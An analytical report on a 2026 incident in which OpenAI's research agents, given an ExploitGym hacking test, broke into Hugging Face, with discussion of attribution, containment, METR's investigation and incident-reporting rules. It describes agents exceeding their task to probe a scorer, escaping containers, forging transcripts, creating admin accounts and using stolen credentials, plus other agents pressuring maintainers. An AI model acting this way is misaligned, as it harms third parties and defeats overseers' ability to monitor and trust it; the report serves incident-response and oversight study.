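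OpenAI connected its own incident to Hugging Face's on 20 July. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service, and as a routine courtesy it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the exchange from a talk OpenAI gave in August and concludes that OpenAI realised from this answer that the two incidents were the same. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

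The credentials alone were fairly weak evidence. Hugging Face had begun replacing its secrets widely as a precaution, and some of the credentials the agents used had been on the public internet, where any criminal could have found them. OpenAI wrote only that the match made a common cause "possible". The hostname is much stronger evidence, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use the name of a server inside OpenAI's research network. Someone trying to frame OpenAI might have planted the hostname, but producing the matching activity in OpenAI's own records would have been much harder. The two companies' evidence was also independent, because it came from separate systems.

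OpenAI gives no time of day for the match, so it can only be placed between 12 and 36 hours after the alert. It came nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face and seven days after their last action there. Eight of those nine days had passed before anyone at OpenAI was looking. (The "ten days" in the Tom's Hardware headline counts to OpenAI's public admission on 21 July.) If the two companies had swapped lists of suspicious server and account names on 17 July, they might have made the link before the agents took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems on the 19th. This depends on whether Hugging Face had found the hostname by then, but OpenAI's report does not date that discovery.

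In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity before the two companies' teams made contact. The facts were still incomplete. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the companies gave materially different accounts of how the systems were breached. It also reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement.

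Even after the responsible models had been identified, shutting them all down was slow. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was off, but on 25 July the company was still stopping training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI had full authority over its own machines, yet getting from attribution to the last shutdown took as long as getting from the break-in to attribution.

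### Which claims each company could support

The table applies the three claims inside "a rogue AI is attacking us": harm, autonomy and the absence of human control.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Autonomy; no human intended it; no known harm | Nothing |
| 27 June | The same, with agents now moving through OpenAI's network | Nothing |
| 5 July | The same, plus harm to OpenAI's own service | Nothing |
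| 11–13 July | Nothing new | Harm |
| 16 July | Nothing new | Harm and autonomy |
| 19 July | Further harm to OpenAI's own systems, with no known link to Hugging Face | Harm and autonomy |
| 20 July | All three, including harm to Hugging Face | All three, relying on OpenAI for the third |

Harm was the hardest of the three claims for OpenAI to establish, though it is the easiest for a victim. OpenAI's staff could tell from the start that an AI was acting and that nobody had asked for this behaviour, because the agents were its own and it had records of their instructions. They lacked evidence that anyone was being harmed. A security team that is used to waiting for signs of damage can therefore fail to act even when it has the evidence that is hardest for everyone else to get.

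It is debatable whether the agents were ever fully out of control. OpenAI could probably have halted them on 11 July by ending the test, as it did on 19 July. If Hugging Face had known whom to call, one phone call might have been enough to get them stopped. But OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing, and an operator's ability to stop an agent protects people only if the operator knows the agent needs to be stopped.

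### What Hugging Face achieved without attribution

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion a week before anyone knew who was behind it, and at the time it wrongly suspected a human attacker. Evidence of harm was enough to justify closing a hole, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, because these steps would have been right whoever the intruder was. The company took them on its own systems, so it did not have to weigh the chance of cutting off someone innocent.

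This success is easy to overstate. Some of the agents may have been leaving anyway, since Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many runs ended on 12 July for reasons they could not determine. The damage was also limited partly by what the agents were trying to do, since an intruder intent on destruction could have done a great deal of harm in 58 hours. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's later report told Forlini that the agent had made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result.

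Hugging Face protected only itself. The agents kept running at OpenAI and by 19 July had administrator control of a research cluster there. Hugging Face could not have stopped them there without knowing where they were running. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, but according to OpenAI's report, the two companies, rather than the authorities, connected the attack to OpenAI. By late August, according to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

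So a victim can act early without knowing who is responsible, if it can do everything necessary on its own systems. A carrier or government asked to cut off the source on 16 July would have had good evidence of harm, but no reliable evidence about whom to disconnect.

### Whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June

Pausing a test is among the least disruptive forms of containment. It uses up some computing and researchers' time, but it harms no customer, and staff can restart the test later. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a serious escape would do 100 times as much harm as a pause, and that pausing would prevent it. The rule that acting is worthwhile when p > C / (B + C) then implies that OpenAI should have paused if the chance of an escape was above 1/101, or about 1%. On 27 June the responders found agents coordinating through a channel nobody had given them and moving into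 other parts of the network. It is hard to see how they could have judged the risk to be below 1%.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that pausing would have prevented the escape. OpenAI paused the tests on 5 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A pause that only delays the same events by a few days is worth very little. If a pause in June had only a one in ten chance of preventing the escape, B would fall from 100 times the cost of the pause to 10 times, and the threshold would rise to about 9%.

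The July pause failed because responders repaired the flaws they had found and restarted without understanding what the agents were doing. Gruetzemacher warns against this mistake of lifting containment before removing the threat. OpenAI needed a low threshold for stopping and a high one for restarting. For example, it could have required someone to explain the message board before the agents got their tools back.

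The agents had created two administrator accounts in Artifactory on the evening of 26 June, the day before the alert arrived. The responders knew that the agents were misusing Artifactory. If they had checked its list of administrators, they could have discovered the accounts on 27 June. Their colleagues did not discover them until 5 July.

Anyone reading about the June alert today already knows which of OpenAI's alerts mattered, but the people on call did not. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s by asking people to judge how likely historical events had been, after telling some of them how the events had turned out. OpenAI has not said how many alerts like the June one had been harmless. If a hacking test sets off port-sweep alerts every day, the sweep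 alone was poor evidence.

Misjudging the alert is easier to excuse than ignoring what the investigation found, because the alert's importance is clearer in hindsight. By 27 June, unauthorised internet access had already happened. But different people held different parts of the evidence: one team at OpenAI had seen the internet access in May, the on-call responders knew about the message board in June, and the leaders dealing with the outage in July did not realise that there was a message board. OpenAI as a whole had enough evidence, but any one person who had to decide may not have. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI had handled its warnings, so this part of the account has no outside check.

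OpenAI published two versions of its own verdict on 26 August. In its technical report, the company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes that version. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the signals "should have" done so, which is closer to admitting a mistake. Both versions begin "with the benefit of hindsight".

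The company also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That system was not running on these tests. The claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to tune the monitor for its review of past runs. If the current system benefited from the same tuning, it was tested on the same incident that informed its tuning. Even if the claim is accurate, the warning would have been much shorter than the two weeks that the June alert provided.

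OpenAI has since changed its rule for doubtful cases. Responders used to need a reason to stop a test. Now, when one of the most severe alerts comes in, they should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This could have made a large difference on 19 July. Even if the page had taken half an hour to arrive, the deadline would have passed at about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June, because someone would first have had to class a port sweep, in a test of hacking ability, as one of the most severe alerts.

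## Who confirmed the facts about the OpenAI agents

When the two companies matched their evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face already knew from its own records that an AI had attacked it, but it had only OpenAI's word that no human had ordered the attack. OpenAI had a reason to say so, since people forgive an accident more easily than a deliberate break-in. No outsider published a check of OpenAI's claim until 26 August.

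Three investigators checked the facts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models for catastrophic risks. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

### What the investigators found

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

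The best evidence about human intent is the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. As far as the investigators could tell, all or nearly all of the agents started with an ordinary ExploitGym task, which was to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and joined in anyway.

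According to ExploitGym's creators, between 30% and 40% of its programs cannot be broken in the specified way, and agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

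The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported OpenAI's first account in July, which was that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The correction matters for containment because an agent that wants an answer will probably stop when it has one, while an agent that wants to understand the system judging it has reasons to break into other places too.

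All this supports OpenAI's claim that no human ordered the attack, but it does not settle whether OpenAI's training made the attack likely. Once on the board, agents received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some cases. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave that subject out.

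### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered the agents' behaviour but not the safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. They also didn't cover whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else, although The Decoder reported that OpenAI had found compromised credentials on four other platforms. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the tests restarted in July, and they relied mostly on what OpenAI told them about those earlier weeks.

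On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a much broader set of 1,196 only on the third visit, which began on 15 August. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was the name of an agent that was handing out work to hundreds of others, but until then the investigators had thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. With the broader set, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders and concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

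They could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was sensible containment, but it prevented the most informative experiment, putting the model back in the same situation and watching what it did.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to the company had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They wrote that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

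METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. This seems a minor threat to its independence, because the credits were of little use for anything else. A more serious threat, which the investigators themselves describe, was their worry that a harsh report would discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. Anyone who investigates by invitation will feel this pressure. The investigators say it affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

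### Records that the suspects could alter

Some of the transcripts were false. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to fake them. Eventually one group broke out of its container (the sealed environment an agent runs in) and replaced part of the system that carried out its commands. After that, a transcript could show one command while the agent ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print the word REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST.

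All the fakes the investigators found were small tests like this one. They could not rule out better fakes, but they argue that the gap between crude tests and forgery that leaves no trace is wide enough that they would have expected to see some attempts in between. That argument is reasonable for the period they studied, but weaker for the message board, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines it ran on. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted messages, but could not exclude it.

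The possibility of forgery weakens some evidence much more than other evidence. At the invented cloud company, two independent signals had raised the probability of a rogue AI to 49%. Suppose the managers now check the system's own logs and find nothing wrong. If a harmless system produces clean logs 95% of the time and a rogue one 5% of the time, the probability drops to about 5%, far below the 29% threshold for cutting off the region. But if half of all rogue systems can falsify their logs, a rogue system will produce clean logs 52.5% of the time, and the probability drops only to about 35%, which is still above the threshold.

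Logs that incriminate a rogue system are more reliable than logs that clear it, because the system has little reason to forge evidence against itself, though someone trying to frame its developer might. So the finding that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face is fairly reliable, but any finding that they did nothing worse is less so.

A confirmer can avoid this problem by checking a record that the suspect did not or could not alter. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, possibly because they assumed that nobody would score it. Hugging Face's logs were on another company's systems. The investigators found in the transcripts that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, which matched Hugging Face's account. This match was stronger evidence than any number of further transcripts from OpenAI would have been.

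The investigators also had a conflict of interest in their own tools. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts that often ran to millions of words, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI, asked to review the summary, suggested that the first had exaggerated. The investigators noticed no outright lies but were not confident that they would have caught one. Using a model from another developer would have removed this conflict of interest, though that model would have made mistakes too.

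### The candidates for confirmer

Several parties could confirm a suspicion, and each lacks something.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Instructions, transcripts, the model, all staff | Knows its own systems best | Least of all | Hours, once it knows to look |
| A hired security firm, such as CrowdStrike | Whatever its client allows | Tracing intrusions through networks | Its client pays it | Hours to days, with a contract in place |
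| A non-profit evaluator | Whatever the developer allows | Testing models and reading their reasoning | Often takes no fee, but needs the developer's goodwill | In July, nine days to arrive and 28 more to publish |
| A government institute | By agreement, or by law where one exists | Testing models | No commercial stake, but may have run the test itself | Depends on what it arranged beforehand |
| The victim | Its own systems | Varies widely | Independent of the developer, but an injured party | Hours for the harm; cannot settle who is in control |

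The developer is the quickest source of confirmation, and its lack of independence matters less for some answers than for others. When OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, people could believe it at once because the admission was so damaging to the company. A denial would have been weak evidence, and could have been sincere but wrong, since OpenAI did not know on 11 July what its agents were doing. A carrier that asks a developer whether an attack is coming from its systems can therefore act on a "yes" within minutes, but needs someone else to check a "no", or a claim that nobody ordered the attack, since that claim helps the developer.

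An evaluator called to an incident should be able to show that its own tests did not cause it. A government institute seems the natural choice for that role, and a standing body such as the European Union's scientific panel of independent experts might also suit it, but institutes that test dangerous models can cause incidents too. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), but as the operator, it could no more certify its own account than OpenAI could. Non-profits face the same difficulty. In a security update at the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that it had done a first scan of its own evaluations and had no evidence so far of agents hacking third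 parties.

According to the same update, attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March and probed its public systems in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, an outsider with deep access to several AI companies is an attractive target, so the companies have a fair reason to be cautious about what information they share externally.

The critic SE Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Social ties could well soften a judgement about whether a company is safe, but they matter less when the question is whether a server name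 appears in a log. The objection about authority is the more serious one in an emergency, when a company under suspicion would have the strongest motive to withdraw access.

### Evaluators already inside the building

Evaluators who already work at a company could start without the nine-day wait and would see more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support its argument. The behaviour began during training, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model.

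Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

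A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and work internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

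These evaluators could probably confirm some facts within hours. A carrier deciding whether to block traffic needs to know whether it comes from the developer's systems and whether anyone there ordered it or can stop it, but not why 700 agents attacked a company. In July, one exchange about stolen credentials was enough to connect the two incidents. An evaluator who could search the developer's logs directly might have made that connection on the day Hugging Face disclosed its incident.

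Even a large investigation can go quickly once investigators have the data. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the METR and Redwood team process 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), ten times the original limit. At an assumed average of five million tokens per transcript, one pass through all 1,300 transcripts would take about 16 minutes. Most of the delay came from reaching an agreement, getting complete data and catching the analysis agents' mistakes. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards also obstructed the team at first, much as other companies' safeguards had obstructed Hugging Face. A company can deal with most of these problems before anything goes wrong.

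It is less clear whether anyone has asked the evaluators to do this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closest in September, when he included "report incidents" among the tasks of embedded evaluators in the pledge that Gyges quotes. He set no deadline there and did not say who should receive the reports. The assessments at OpenAI, as the company describes them, are research projects. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and to test its monitoring. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people. One of its topics, whether models try to subvert their controls while OpenAI uses them internally, overlaps with what happened in July. But a finding reported months later would come too late to help anyone decide whether to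 disconnect a network.

Being on call would also take many more people. For one person to be on duty at all times, each member of a team of six would have to cover 28 hours a week, which would leave little time for the assessments they are there to make.

Several of OpenAI's terms would hinder an incident investigation even if the mandate allowed one. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen these relationships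 over time. Before the attack, different people at OpenAI held different parts of the evidence, and an assessor who could neither read the messages nor approach people freely would have had trouble putting them together.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week agreement, starting in early December, that prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of them. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management would see them, but a victim or a carrier would not.

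### Why developers limit access

The companies' reasons for withholding information are mostly about what competitors and criminals could learn from it. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore can't check much of the basis for METR's conclusions.

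A British House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He conceded that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

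Byrne's distinction is even more useful in an emergency. Trade secrets are a good reason to limit what an evaluator publishes, but a much weaker reason to limit what the evaluator may look at. A carrier needs to know that the traffic is coming from this company and that nobody there ordered it, and telling the carrier this reveals no training secrets. Security is a better reason to limit access, because each additional person with access gives a thief another way in. Companies can reduce that risk by having evaluators work on site and on company equipment, as Anthropic does.

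### The first 72 hours, and the months after

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post, has the most detailed proposal for how outsiders should take part in the first days. Xiyue calls it an early-stage proposal meant to attract criticism. It divides the work into four overlapping periods.

1. In the first six hours, the developer secures the logs, records which versions of the model are involved and, where possible, pauses access to the model. It keeps what people observed separate from what they think it means.
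2. By hour 24, the developer writes a preliminary report that ranks the possible explanations and states how confident it is in its conclusions. It may not certify its own account as final. An independent evaluator with secure access to the evidence has to be able to challenge it.
3. From hour 24 to hour 48, more experts assess what happened and how far it could spread, and accountable officials decide what to do.
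4. By the third day, the public learns whether access to the model is paused, who is investigating and when to expect more news. Details that would help someone repeat the attack go only to those who need them.

The division between experts and officials fits the threshold formula. Experts can estimate p, the probability that the system is rogue. The losses B and C depend on whose interests count and how much, which experts have no special standing to decide.

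OpenAI met parts of this timetable after the alert of 19 July. It began stopping the tests within six hours, matched its evidence with Hugging Face's by hour 36 and went public on 21 July. But Xiyue wants an independent evaluator involved on the first day, and METR's team didn't arrive until about the tenth day.

The timetable would not have helped in the week before the alert, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was an incident. Xiyue wants a trusted channel, set up in advance, between the developer, the evaluator, the officials and the bodies that oversee them. That channel would have excluded Hugging Face, which held half of the evidence that identified the attacker. Victims and carriers need access to it too. They could, for example, send the same list of suspicious server names to evaluators inside each major developer, and each evaluator could search that company's logs without showing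 the list to its competitors.

According to The Decoder, METR called in July for AI companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead, or at least thoroughly review, an investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would ask which training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. The August investigation was of this narrower kind, and answered most of METR's questions about what the agents did but none about how training had led to it.

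An investigation that takes months is too slow to help decide whether to cut a system off, but is much better suited to deciding when to let it run again. In July OpenAI resumed its tests two days after pausing them, when it had closed the known holes but the agents' behaviour was still unexplained. Waiting for a full investigation would have delayed the tests by at least weeks, a real drawback, though almost entirely for OpenAI.

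## Whether reporting triggers fire in time, tested on ten AI incidents

Evaluators and officials can check an incident only if they know about it. They would often have to hear about it from the developer, and most rules that require developers to report apply only after someone has been harmed, which may be too late for a suspected rogue AI. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state judged the attack on Hugging Face to fall below the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law.

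### Eight questions in a fixed order

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that could work earlier. The rule is for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from several countries. An assessor uses eight criteria to choose one of three outcomes: escalate (mobilise an international response), alert (share information or offer support) or discard (no international action).

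1. Was AI a cause? If not, discard. If the evidence is weak, the case stays open while someone looks for more.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military AI, but the framework excludes nothing.
3. Has one of three immediate triggers occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the removal of a dangerous model's weights, if nobody has confirmed that they are contained; and a developer's lack of "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system. Any of them means escalate, even if no harm has occurred.
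4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? Incidents with a common cause count as one if they fall within a set period, which is about 30 days for a shared technical fault and up to 90 days for similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has serious harm occurred? The assessor rates each type of harm from 1 to 5, and a 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") means escalate.
6. Has harm reached a second country, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? If so, escalate. Some milder cases of spread lead to an alert.
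7. Has an incident that is no longer spreading left permanent damage with consequences abroad? If so, escalate.
8. Was there a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, from a failure that other systems may share? If so, alert. Otherwise, discard.

Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and left out intent, because responders can rarely establish it at the first assessment. Under this framework, reporting an attack doesn't require showing that no human ordered it, which is the hardest of the three claims about a rogue AI to establish.

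### How the ten incidents came out

The team then took ten incidents through the questions.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
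| Researchers found an open database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Could be severe if many agents did it |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No established link to AI |
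| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Severe harm from linked incidents |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence filled websites with propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm |

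All five escalations were based on harm that had already happened. The third criterion, the only one that can escalate a case before any harm, did not apply to any of the ten incidents. It applied only when the team altered the facts, for example by supposing that an AI had helped to make the ricin. The exercise therefore provides almost no evidence that the early triggers work. It also gives only an outcome for each incident, not the day on which an assessor would have reached it with the evidence then available.

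This was a desk exercise on a small sample, which the team chose to cover different kinds of risk. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might judge differently, and their paper is inconsistent. They rate the combined harm from the Grok images at 3 in one place and at 4 to 5 in another. They also discard the military case as out of scope, although the second criterion excludes nothing.

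### Why the loss-of-control case produced only an alert

In February 2026, a coding agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a maintainer rejected it, the agent researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias and "gatekeeping". Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

Gomez and colleagues were confident that an AI had caused the incident. They judged that the third criterion did not apply, because the agent had stayed within the environment it was running in and its developer could still intervene. The harm, which they rated 2 to 3, was to one person's reputation and was not spreading. The case still warranted an alert under the last criterion, because large numbers of agents that retaliate against human oversight could do severe harm.

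An alert seems about right for one hostile blog post, but the reasoning behind it is doubtful. The criterion is whether the developer lacks *confirmed* ability to stop the system. If nobody knows who the developer is, nobody has confirmed this ability, so on a literal reading the case should have been escalated. The team in effect assumed that someone was in control. The same assumption would keep a far more dangerous anonymous agent from triggering the criterion until it had hurt someone. The drawback of the literal reading is that it would send every misbehaving agent with an unknown owner to an international body. A compromise would be to give the operator a short time to come forward and show that it can stop the agent, and to escalate if nobody does and the agent has dangerous capabilities.

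The wording would also have mattered at OpenAI. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders knew that agents were using a software service to reach other parts of the company's network. The third criterion probably would not have applied, because OpenAI could still have ended the test. But Gomez and colleagues' summary describes the same trigger as "an AI system that has evaded the control of its frontier developer", which is a much better fit for agents that had made themselves administrators of that service. A law that copied the summary might therefore have required a report in June.

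### Escalating before anyone is hurt

According to Gomez and colleagues, escalating before harm is confirmed is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the source of the danger and the harm.

The Hugging Face attack clearly met the last of these conditions, since OpenAI had the agents' instructions and Hugging Face had evidence of the damage. Time was also short, because the agents were inside for only about 58 hours. It is much less clear that severe and irreversible harm was likely. The agents turned out to be looking for information about a scoring system, but nobody at Hugging Face knew that during the attack. A rule that requires responders to show that severe harm is likely brings back much of the problem it was meant to solve. The three immediate triggers avoid this because whoever writes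 the rule decides in advance which events are dangerous enough, and the responder only has to recognise one.

Recognising a reportable incident requires a definition that people can apply and data that somebody has. Gomez and colleagues found both lacking in many of their cases, and conclude that triggers written before the definitions and data exist may be "formally complete but operationally unimplementable". For instance, a developer can see that someone has copied its model's weights, but not what the thief does with them. If the duty to report begins only when someone dies, the developer may never learn that it has to report. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors found the Russian influence campaign, which produced no signal in any developer's systems.

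Patterns are even harder to detect, because only someone who receives reports from all the companies involved can see that they had similar failures. Even within one company, whether two events count as related can depend on the period chosen. OpenAI's agents first used the flawed software service to reach the internet on 26 May, and the port-sweep alert came 32 days later. An assessor who strictly applied the 30-day period would have treated the two events as unrelated.

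The developer usually has the earliest evidence and the least reason to share it. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should therefore be compulsory. Their argument is good only if the trigger for reporting is something the developer can observe.

### What California and the EU require

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incidents". The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception,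 in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The Hugging Face attack was this kind of event, but it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The deception clause comes closer to applying, because some agents tampered with the system that carried out their commands in a way that could make their transcripts false. A lawyer could dispute whether they were deceiving OpenAI or only an imagined scorer, and whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe. The developer judges this first, because it decides whether to file a report.

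The law normally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone. So unless the model has also deceived its developer, a loss of control that seems likely to injure people tomorrow, but hasn't yet hurt anyone, does not trigger the 24-hour deadline.

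The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident mostly by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, such as AI that controls critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for those who sign it. The table gives the EU rules as they stood in April 2026, when Gomez and colleagues assessed them.

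| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |

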